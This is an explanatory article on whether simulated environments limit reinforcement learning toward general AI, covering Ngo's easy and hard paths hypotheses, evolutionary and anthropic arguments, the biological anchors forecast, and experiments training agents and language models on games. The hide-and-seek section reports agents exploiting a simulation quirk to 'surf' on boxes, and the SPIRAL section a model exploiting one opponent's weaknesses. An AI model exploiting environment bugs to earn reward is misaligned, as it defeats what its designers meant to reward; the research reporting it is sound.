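# Simulated environments as a bottleneck for reinforcement learning toward general AI, and the biological anchors argument

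## What an environment is, and four ways it could hold back general AI

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training AI by trial and error. A model acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm then makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The thing the model acts on is called its environment, and may be a chessboard, a simulated robot arm, a copy of a web shop or a folder of computer code. The environment limits what the model can learn, so a program trained only on chess will not learn to fold laundry.

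Since 2020, researchers have argued over whether a lack of suitable environments could delay general AI, meaning AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Some think the necessary simulated worlds would be too detailed, too rare or too expensive to supply. Others expect simple worlds, automatically generated worlds or very large budgets to be enough. The claim that "environments are a bottleneck" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

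### How reinforcement learning works

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole procedure. The current arrangement of marks on the board is the *state*. Placing a mark in an empty square is an *action*, and one complete game is an *episode*. The program receives a reward only when the game ends, 1 for a win and 0 for any other result. Its rule for choosing a move in each state is its *policy*.

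The program starts with the legal moves and no information about which ones are good. In one simple method, it keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning from every state: 1 for boards it has won, 0 for boards it has lost or drawn, and 0.5 for all the rest. It usually plays the move with the best estimate but sometimes tries another at random, because otherwise it would never discover a move it had underrated. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the previous state a tenth of the way toward the estimate for the new one. The first win raises the position just before it from 0.5 to 0.55. The next time play passes through that position, the position one step earlier rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, the final reward comes to affect the estimates all the way back to the opening move. Nine squares with three possible contents each make at most 19,683 states, which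 fit easily in a table. Harder problems have far too many states, so a neural network replaces the table, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the key concepts of RL, gives a formula for the probability of an episode that separates the environment's share from the policy's. For an episode with two actions it comes to:

P(episode) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁)

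Here ρ(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, π(a₀ | s₀) is the probability that the policy picks action a₀ in that state, and P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the probability that state s₁ follows. Training changes only the π terms to raise the expected *return*, which is the total reward in an episode, averaged over all the episodes that might occur. The starting states, transitions and reward are part of the environment, and the policy improves only at situations the environment produces.

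The same scheme covers a language model that repairs software. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the policy is a model with 14 billion weights. It works in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer without an internet connection, which holds the code of a real project with a real bug. Each action is a typed command, such as one to list the files, edit a file or run the tests. After each command, the model receives the text that a programmer would see on the screen. That text is an *observation*, a partial view of the state, because the full state includes every file the model has not yet opened. The episode ends when the model submits its repair, and the reward then depends on the project's tests. *SWE-World* (2026) gives the usual rule: the reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a repair that passes nine out of ten required tests gets 0.

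A single 0 or 1 at the end of a long string of commands gives a model little to learn from. A common remedy is to have the model attempt the same bug many times and compare the attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, explain that training can favour the successful strategy when some attempts succeed and others fail, but that the model learns nothing from a bug it always or never fixes.

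The tests in this example are the *verifier*, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the job was done and sets the reward. In the code-repair training of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), most of the bugs came without a runnable copy of the software, so a second language model acted as the verifier and scored the proposed repairs.

A *task* is one goal with its own starting state and its own test of success, such as fixing a particular bug in a particular version of a project, checked by particular tests. The environment is everything the model acts on, including the rules that produce its next observation, the tasks and the rewards. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) define it similarly broadly in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, counting users and other AI agents as part of it. A working copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds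 of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, while a coding environment often has just one.

Researchers use the word "environment" loosely, which causes confusion when they count environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments from tasks more sharply than most papers do. It defines an environment as an executable set of rules, and a task as a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a verifier placed on top of those rules. By this definition, a thousand new exercises in the same spreadsheet program add a thousand tasks but no new environment. A new environment has to differ in something the agent can detect by interacting, such as the available actions, the way the world responds, what the agent observes or the feedback it receives.

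### Simulated worlds, then text, then both

During the 2010s, many researchers expected general AI to come from agents raised in simulated worlds. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls roughly this period the "era of simulation". RL matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. OpenAI's early plan was similar, according to *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao. The company built Gym, a standard collection of RL environments, and then World of Bits and Universe, two projects meant to turn the internet and the computer into a game. The reasoning was that an agent that mastered every digital world would be a digital general AI. OpenAI later won at Dota and trained a robotic hand. But by Yao's account, it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and its agents'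 skill in one domain did not transfer to another.

*Pretraining*, the approach that overtook this one, hardly used environments. A neural network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next word or piece of a word, without taking any actions. The text supplies the right answer at every position, so a page of prose yields hundreds of corrections, while a whole episode of bug fixing yields a single number. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, many facts and some of the reasoning that people have written down.

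Yao argues that the earlier agents lacked this. A network that starts from random weights and types random commands will practically never repair a bug, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. A pretrained model already has some grasp of bug reports, tests and programming languages, so a few of its early attempts succeed, and RL can strengthen whatever those attempts had in common. Yao adds that a language model can reason in words before it acts, and credits this with much of its ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

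So RL came back as a stage after pretraining. Developers first used it on language models mainly to produce answers that people liked better. Barber and Denain date the current wave, which aims at capability, to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since widened the range of tasks and put more computation into this stage. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then used RL to generate a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. They expect this kind of experience to eventually dwarf human data.

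Two texts from 2020 opened the debate about environments, at a time when pretraining had begun to show its strength and RL on language models was still marginal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in a post that environments which push training toward general intelligence may be rare. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) is a long forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had asked for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In Epoch AI's summary, the forecast treats computation as the key bottleneck and estimates when a developer could afford enough of it to train such a system.

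Both authors were writing before anyone knew how far RL would get starting from a pretrained model. An environment that has to produce intelligence from nothing must provide much more than one that improves a model already trained on most of the public internet. Some of the arguments below depend heavily on which kind of environment the writer means.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls environments a bottleneck for general AI may mean any of the following.

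1. **Few environments reward general intelligence.** In most worlds some narrow skill is the easiest way to earn more reward, so training settles on the narrow skill and stays there.
2. **Simulations are not faithful enough.** The agent learns the habits of the simulation, and its skills fail wherever the real world behaves differently.
3. **Simulating the environment takes too much computation.** RL needs a very large number of episodes, and in each of them a computer has to work out how the world responds to every action. This is the *running cost*.
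4. **People cannot build enough good environments and tasks.** Each task needs a starting state, a clear goal and a verifier that the model cannot fool. The labour, money and computation that go into making them are the *building cost*.

These claims are separate, and one can hold without the others, as Go shows. A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, so fidelity is perfect. A programmer can write the rules in an afternoon, and a computer can place a stone in a tiny fraction of a second. Yet the programs that beat the world's best players could do nothing except play. If Go holds back general AI, it does so only in the sense of the first claim.

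A weather model is nearly the opposite. It divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them, which takes a supercomputer. Weather services have already built such models, and the models are accurate enough for people to plan harvests by them. But an agent inside one would have almost nothing to do, so an enormous amount of computation would provide very little training.

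Huang and colleagues give a good example of poor fidelity causing problems on its own. Early work on computer-using agents relied largely on questions about fixed screenshots of web pages. Screenshots cost little to collect and almost nothing to run, and computer use covers a very broad range of activities. But the resulting agents were brittle on live websites, where windows pop up without warning and two buttons can look nearly alike.

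Bug fixing illustrates the last claim separately from the others. The sandbox runs the real software, so the simulation hardly differs from reality, and running a set of tests usually takes little compute. Even so, *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes good software engineering tasks as scarce.

The four possible obstacles interact. For instance, a more faithful copy of a program generally takes more work to build, and a finer-grained physical simulation takes longer to run. The obstacles still need different remedies. Faster chips would cut running costs but wouldn't help a developer who doesn't know which kind of environment rewards general intelligence.

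The Go and weather examples also show the difference between two properties that people tend to merge when they ask for "realistic" or "rich" environments. *Fidelity* is how closely a simulation's behaviour matches that of the real system it represents. *Complexity* is how many distinct situations and strategies an environment contains, whether or not it resembles anything real. Go has more legal positions than the observable universe has atoms, but it resembles almost nothing outside the game. The weather model has high fidelity, but it contains no strategies for an agent that cannot act on the weather. Huang and colleagues also separate the two, treating complexity as a property of the tasks an environment sets and realism as whether its observations agree with the real world. An argument that general AI needs complex worlds therefore does not show that it needs faithful ones, which are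 often much more expensive.

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most. Suppose that doubling the supply of good tasks would bring some capability forward by a year, and doubling the supply of chips would bring it forward by two months. Tasks would then be the bottleneck, even for a developer that spent ten times as much on chips. Barber and Denain can therefore call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck" while noting that developers spend far more on computation.

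Bottlenecks also change, because once one input becomes plentiful, something else limits progress. Zhang and colleagues describe such a shift from fixed datasets to interactive worlds. A claim that environments are the bottleneck therefore needs to specify a date and a goal. Barber and Denain consider what limits the next round of improvement in existing models, whereas Ngo was looking decades ahead, to general intelligence. A shortage of spreadsheet tasks this year could seriously hurt companies that sell AI to offices but have little bearing on Ngo's question.

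## Which environments reward general intelligence

Most forecasts of general AI in 2020 focused on computing power and algorithms. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, argued that environments deserved more attention, because a powerful learning algorithm might lack an environment in which it could learn general intelligence.

Ngo has no precise definition of general intelligence, but he later described several aspects of it in a podcast interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A generally intelligent agent copes with a wide range of environments, learns a new task from a few examples, and can act coherently for weeks or months. In all these cases, memorised rules of thumb are no longer enough. An agent that only meets one kind of problem can memorise what works, so it doesn't need anything more general.

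### Two questions about a training landscape

Ngo pictures training as movement over a landscape. If a network had only two adjustable weights, every possible setting would be a point on a map. The height at each point would be the network's *loss*, a measure of how badly it performs in its environment. Training starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. A real network has billions of weights, but the procedure is the same. Suppose that some settings would make the network generally intelligent.

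Whether training reaches those settings depends partly on how much lower they lie than the rest of the map, meaning how far a general agent outperforms a narrow one in that environment. It also depends on whether the slopes lead there. A walker who only goes downhill can get stuck in a *local minimum*, a hollow where every small step goes up even though there is much lower ground elsewhere. In Ngo's argument, the hollows are mostly narrow, specialised skills.

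Chess does not reward general intelligence because a general reasoner has no advantage there over a program that can only play chess. An environment that rewarded only an original proof of a very hard theorem would favor general mathematical ability over any narrow skill. But a network with random weights would never earn a reward, and neither would any slightly altered version of it, so training would have no differences in reward to learn from.

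The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments strongly favour general agents and also allow training to reach them through gradual improvement. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, and that joining many separate tasks into one big environment doesn't necessarily produce one. Developers would then need some special feature to keep models from getting stuck in local optima. Ngo mentions competition among many agents, realistic simulations and particular kinds of human feedback as candidates.

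These are two ends of a spectrum. Which environments reward general intelligence also depends partly on the training algorithm. Local minima would not matter to a perfect optimiser, which could jump straight to the lowest point. Ngo assumes something close to current methods, which take small downhill steps and can get stuck.

### Why the paths might be hard

Researchers have repeatedly picked a task that seemed to require general intelligence, then built a system that did the task without it. Ngo cites chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft. The resulting agents had skills useful only inside the game. Ngo suggests that anyone who believes they have now found a task that requires general intelligence should ask how they differ from the earlier researchers who believed the same.

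Three games are limited evidence, since each has a single fixed set of rules and was always likely to have a narrow solution. They are better evidence about single tasks than about large, varied collections of tasks, which the hard paths hypothesis also covers.

Ngo's explanation for the pattern would also apply to collections. Neural networks are very good at learning exactly what the feedback rewards, and large ones can even memorise random feedback. Because loss is always measured on a specific task, developers have no principled way to reward a model for doing that task in a manner that would carry over to very different ones. A program that has learned to recognise cats in one set of photographs usually recognises them in new photographs, but general intelligence has to extend to much less similar tasks. People can do mathematics, for example, although they never evolved to do it.

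Training on a wider range of tasks helps, but nobody can cover everything a general AI would have to do. Developers can also use *regularisation*, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ngo expects regularisation to be very helpful, but does not know how far it can turn a hard-path environment into an easy-path one. The worry has continued since the game-playing era. The newsletter issue *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3, Runway's Interactive Worlds, Disney's Alliance With OpenAI* describes developers building many simulated environments so that a model can practise a narrow set of tasks, while people generalise much more widely after far less practice.

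The argument also depends on designers not building general reasoning into a network's structure, which would make its environment matter less. Ngo expects that they won't, and cites the AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods that exploit more computation tend eventually to outperform methods with a lot of built-in human insight. On that view, future networks will be powerful learners with few built-in biases, and their environments will largely determine what they learn. By the time of the interview with Filan, Ngo was less sure of this, and described how much structure designers must build in as a very open question.

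### What human evolution can show

Ngo argues that a selection effect weakens the case for using human evolution as evidence that environments suited to general intelligence are common, even though nobody designed the environment in which humans evolved. If general intelligence evolved on only one of a million planets with life, everyone who wondered how easily it evolves would live on that planet. They would see that it had evolved there, just as they would if it had evolved on all million planets.

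Our history could still favour easy paths if our ancestors' circumstances looked unremarkable. Ngo doesn't think they do. The post lists ten traits and conditions that may have pushed humans toward general intelligence:

- large groups
- the calories in cooked meat
- the need to coordinate while hunting
- sexual selection
- a long childhood with parental care
- the benefits of teaching
- the benefits of detecting people who break norms
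- dexterous fingers
- vocal ability
- sharp senses

This leaves out anything that mattered mainly by making brains bigger, and Ngo expects that there are other factors nobody has identified.

We can't use a list like this to estimate how many environments reward general intelligence without knowing how many of its items were necessary. Suppose each of the ten items occurs independently in a third of environments. Then about 98% of environments qualify if any one item is enough, but only one in 59,049 qualifies if all ten are necessary. The real traits are surely not independent, but the gap between these answers is enormous, and evolutionary history gives little help in choosing between them.

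In philosophy of biology, Peter Godfrey-Smith's *environmental complexity thesis*, from his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, holds that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. Complexity here means variety, especially in conditions that call for different behaviour, since a fixed habit would be enough if conditions never varied.

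Variety alone does not make flexible behaviour advantageous, however. An animal whose food is on the left 80% of the time can find food on 80% of its trips by always going left. If it instead follows a scent that indicates the correct side 70% of the time, it finds food on only 70% of its trips and also needs a brain that can process the scent. Following the scent is better only if it leads to enough extra food to outweigh the energy that brain uses. So a varied environment can reward some flexibility without rewarding anything close to general intelligence.

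*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that greater intelligence often requires more energy or a slower childhood, and that in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Perhaps these drawbacks alone explain why most species are less intelligent than humans.

Ngo removes that explanation with a thought experiment. An animal species is given as many neurons as a human, but its brain magically stays at its current size and weight and needs no energy. Its body is also held fixed, so only the structure and contents of the brain can evolve. The species then evolves for a hundred million years or so without human interference. The more common easy-path environments are, the more species should become generally intelligent under these conditions.

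Ngo expects that almost any species would gain some narrow skills useful for its way of life, but that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from communication. Language may not help social animals much either, since no species but ours has even a rudimentary one. Most animals also lack the limbs to use complex tools, and some might soon get so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence would help them little.

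Ngo's claim is about what elephants would do if given the chance. One commenter instead summarised it as saying that elephants didn't evolve human-level intelligence despite their huge brains, long lives and social groups. A reply in the comments explains why this is weak evidence of what they would do: whichever species reached that level first would be the one asking why the others hadn't.

Nobody can run this experiment, so its result is only an intuition. Ngo also concedes that the selection effect would bias even a real result. Chimpanzees are so similar to humans that their success would tell us little. More distant species might share some lucky factor with us, such as sexual selection. DNA's limited storage capacity is another possible factor, since it could have acted as a kind of regularisation and kept animals from settling into narrow skills. An AI's training environment would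 include neither by default.

AI developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can design environments to reward general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving agents a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. Ngo accepts that deliberate design will help in some ways, such as by supplying language, but expects other features, such as flexible physical interaction and scientific reasoning, to be harder to identify or build. Scientific reasoning might require a training set with thousands or millions of example theories, and Ngo expects that needing one would slow developers down significantly even if they could assemble it.

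Ngo concludes that the hard paths hypothesis is plausible and that, because human evolution provides so little evidence against it, people should expect general AI somewhat later than they otherwise would.

### How much difference the selection effect makes

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Human-level intelligence may develop on most planets with life, or it may take so much luck that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. Whether our existence helps to distinguish these possibilities depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is still disputed.

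A coin toss illustrates the dispute. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, each in a separate room. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who actually exist. Since you'd wake up in a room either way, heads and tails remain equally likely. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist, so tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads.

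The self-indication assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would exist if that were true. This effect can outweigh almost any contrary evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to reaching such a strong empirical conclusion almost without looking at the world. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the details of evolutionary history matter.

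Abilities that evolved more than once are particularly informative. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every ability needed for their intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they'll find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also evolved memory and tool use. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal was therefore probably not a fluke.

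The evidence is incomplete for both the early and late stages of the evolution of intelligence. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor might have had some obscure but essential trait that all its descendants inherited. No lineage besides ours has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom warn that octopus or crow intelligence may not scale up, just as the methods chess programs use to beat people do not adapt easily to other tasks. But the first species to reach human level may prevent others from following, so the lack of a second one is not strong evidence that the last stage was hard.

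The timing of evolution provides another clue. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to people picking a series of locks by trial and error within one hour, where we hear only about those who succeed. One lock might normally take an hour and another a hundred hours, but in successful attempts both take perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, because anyone who spent much longer on either ran out of time. The time left after the last lock also tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next.

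In this comparison, the hour is the period during which Earth can support life, and a hard lock is a *hard step*, an evolutionary change that would normally take longer than that whole period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for about another billion years, which suggests only a handful of hard steps, spaced hundreds of millions of years apart. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since.

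The forecaster Ege Erdil applied this reasoning to Cotra's biological anchors report in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Cotra's most conservative estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI is all the computation animal nervous systems have done over evolutionary history, about 1e41 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Erdil points out that this may be far too low if evolution usually fails to produce general intelligence, because a developer repeating the process might have to simulate many Earths before one succeeded.

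In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt describe how Erdil estimated the size of the correction. Erdil started from Hanson's model of alien civilisations, whose median scenario has one expanding civilisation arising per 10²⁰ planets. The correction may require less than 10²⁰ times as much computation because, as the AI researcher John Schulman had commented, running many searches in parallel and keeping the best is far less useful than running one search for much longer.

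In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ while success remains unlikely. With six hard steps, which is about Hanson's estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, so a search about 2,000 times as long would make up for odds of one in 10²⁰. With twelve steps, the search would need to be about 46 times as long, and with three, nearly 5 million times as long. Erdil concluded that correcting for such odds would probably raise Cotra's figure by no more than about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), to at most 1e47 FLOP.

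General intelligence may also have evolved without a hard step. Erdil argues that the abilities relevant to it may all have developed in the last 10 million years. If hard steps are around 300 million years apart, that is too short to include one. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

Shulman and Bostrom mention that the model also cannot detect one kind of rapid dead end. Suppose an early nervous system design quickly fills every available niche but can never develop into human-level intelligence. Planets where this happens have no observers, and on the few that get a better design, evolution follows much the same timetable as on Earth. This matters for Ngo's purposes because such a dead end closely resembles his local minimum. A reassuring timetable is therefore poor evidence against hard paths.

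Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a very bad guide to AI training. People learn during their lives and pass on some of what they learn through culture. By Pope's rough calculation, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. If so, much of what people can do may depend more on the knowledge around them as they grow up than on the environment that shaped their genes, and AI developers can supply a lot of that knowledge as text.

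### The objections of 2020

One commenter on Ngo's post objected that researchers at the time had no shortage of environments. The lack of a simulator had not kept anyone from solving Go. Agents still struggled with existing Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, so the commenter saw no point in adding hundreds more. OpenAI's Universe had offered plenty of tasks and still failed. GPT-3, OpenAI's recent large language model, had not gone through all of its training text once.

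Ngo agreed that the case for environments being a bottleneck was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades. But an unsolved environment isn't necessarily useful, and mastering Montezuma's Revenge might not bring general AI any closer. Ngo asked whether researchers would know what to train on to get much closer to general AI if they suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If not, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them in the meantime.

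Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued that AI can skip some of the hardest parts of evolution. Speaking is useful only if others can understand, and understanding is useful only if others speak. Similarly, there may be little pressure to evolve the abilities that create a technological society until such a society exists. Byrnes suspected that chicken-and-egg problems like these were why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. A model trained on human writing doesn't face them, because the language already exists. Ngo liked this point and edited the post to reflect it. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later discussion, contains the related argument that chimpanzees evolved without a cumulative culture, so evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that such a culture rewards, whereas AIs train in one from the beginning.

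Byrnes and Ngo disagreed more about GPT-3's weaknesses. Byrnes thought its architecture limited it. GPT-3 is a *transformer*, a type of network that learns more from the same text than earlier types did, and Byrnes expected a future type to learn to reason from text prediction alone. Ngo suspected that the problem was the task. If a model could predict text so well without reasoning, perhaps the task did not require reasoning, just as winning at chess had turned out not to. A better network might then predict text even more accurately and still not reason. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, broadly agreed with Ngo but added that nobody yet knew whether larger transformers would learn to reason.

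Later models are evidence against Byrnes's view on this. Developers kept the transformer, added RL on problems with checkable answers, and got much better reasoning. This supports Ngo's view that the training task matters a great deal. But it fits poorly with the hard paths hypothesis, because the tasks that worked were mostly mathematics and programming problems, which are not especially exotic.

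Shah had expected general AI later than many colleagues did, largely because hard paths seemed plausible. In 2020, GPT-3 turned out to be quite general, so Shah thought it more likely that good environments are easy to design, and expected general AI sooner. Ngo also took GPT-3 as evidence that the environment mattered less than the post had suggested. In the later interview with Filan, Ngo called GPT-3 perhaps the best example so far of a shift from narrow to wide-ranging ability, because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

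### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about experiments:

| What researchers can observe | If easy paths are common | If easy paths are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Training on many ordinary tasks | Agents also improve at tasks very unlike the ones they practised | Improvement stays close to the practised tasks |
| Changing the type of environment | Quite different environments produce similar general abilities | General abilities appear only with certain features and vanish without them |
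| Adding computation in the same environment | Abilities keep getting broader | Scores on the training tasks rise while breadth stalls |
| Mastering a new "hallmark" task | The skill comes with wider abilities | The result is another specialist |

Ngo never put a number on "rare", so people could still argue over a mixed result. An experiment's starting point also matters a lot, because a pretrained model may have learned much of its generality from text. If it then improves broadly in RL, that shows text followed by RL is a good path, but not that RL environments would have been enough by themselves. To test whether simulated worlds can produce general abilities from nothing, researchers have to start with random weights.

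Easy-path environments could be extremely rare without delaying general AI, if developers already have one. Ngo's post mentions a possible world in which training on the entire internet provides an easy path.

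## What agents trained in simple environments have learned

If simple, cheap environments could produce general ability, developers would have little need for rare, realistic or expensive ones. Researchers tested this idea in the 2010s with agents that usually started from random weights, with no prior knowledge. The main experiments since 2025 have started from language models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

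### Agents that started from nothing

Most game-playing agents of the 2010s learned one game and could do nothing else. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a more interesting test because it had competition among several agents and a simulated physical world, two of the features that Ngo later suggested might push agents toward general intelligence.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. No agent was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which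 gave the hiders time to prepare.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. Some 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the shelter walls. Within another 10 million, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers discovered a quirk in the simulation that let an agent stand on a box, grip it and move the box along with itself. The seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and "surfed" to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. Each team's new strategies kept creating harder tasks for the other, without any help from a designer.

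The agents' skills carried over much less impressively. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tests with the same controls and the same kinds of objects. For comparison, they used networks with random weights and agents that had earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tests:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
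- locking boxes in an order they had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites

They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. When the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the networks with random weights, even though building shelters was one of the first things the hiders had learned. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse some of what they had learned about perceiving the arena, but not their skills, which were too entangled to separate.

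This fits the view that a simple environment produces specialists, but the network was tiny, with 1.6 million weights, about 1/2,500 as many as the smallest language model described below.

### Language models that play games

Researchers now run a similar test on pretrained models. They train a model by RL on games or puzzles, then ask it questions on subjects the games or puzzles didn't cover, such as mathematics.

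In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play three games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The reward depended only on who won. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first three models were base models, which come more or less straight from pretraining, while the last two had already had further training.

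| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, nearly the whole gain. Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, about 72% of the game transcripts and 71% of the mathematics solutions worked through the possible cases one at a time. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game transcripts but only 28% of the mathematics solutions.

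The choice of opponent also mattered. A model that always played against the same outside model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play the opponent improves just as fast, so exploiting its weaknesses doesn't work for long. This somewhat supports Ngo's suggestion that competition helps.

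However, the large gains are all on base models, which often do badly on tests for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the base model scored only 13% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, largely because it did not put its answers in the required format. After a stage of imitation on a different mathematical task, it scored 55%. RL then raised the score to 65%, and only that ten-point gain is good evidence that RL improved its mathematics.

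Something similar may have happened in SPIRAL. Against another outside model, the base model won 18.7% of its matches across six games, and the game-trained model won 59.5%. But Liu and colleagues also tested an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which won 57.6%. Even at games, much of the gain from self-play seems to be what a base model would get from the usual training to become an assistant.

The result also shrank when another group repeated it. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's own code. By their figures, its average score on the same eight tests rose from about 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the original gain. About half of this smaller gain came from one test, Minerva. The score on a 2024 competition exam stayed at 10%, and the score on a 2023 one fell from 50% to 45%. These exams are short (the 2024 one has 30 problems, each worth 3.3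 points), so differences of this size could easily be chance.

Feng and colleagues got better results by changing the reward. GPT-4 grades the reasoning in a sample of the games. Training reinforces a win at full strength if the player reasoned in general terms, such as by listing cases and comparing expected values, and less if the player relied on rules of thumb like "King beats Queen". Reasoning that deepens as the game goes on earns a bonus. These changes brought the average to about 43.3 and doubled the 2024 competition score to 20%. But the reward no longer came only from the simple game, because it now included GPT-4's opinion about which kinds of reasoning are useful elsewhere.

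Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, ran a visual version of the experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two games, with 36,000 examples of each. Each Snake example showed two snakes on a ten-by-ten board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves for one of them. Each Rotation example showed two views of an object, and the model had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

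The gains varied a lot by subject. Average scores rose from 54.9 to 81.7 on questions about scenes made of 3D blocks and from 44.8 to 57.1 on geometry. They rose only from 47.7 to 50.6 on visual mathematics and from 45.7 to 47.7 on university-level exam questions. Two controls on the Snake game suggest that the model learned from playing. Its overall average hardly changed when Xie and colleagues rewarded it for matching random moves, and fell when it imitated correct moves instead of learning by RL.

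But the instructions for Snake included some mathematics, in hints written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by counting squares across and up. Training on Snake raised the visual mathematics score from 47.7 to 49.4 with these hints, but only to 48.0 without them. The score on block scenes still rose by more than 25 points without the hints, but answering questions about where objects are is much closer to playing Snake than solving mathematics problems is.

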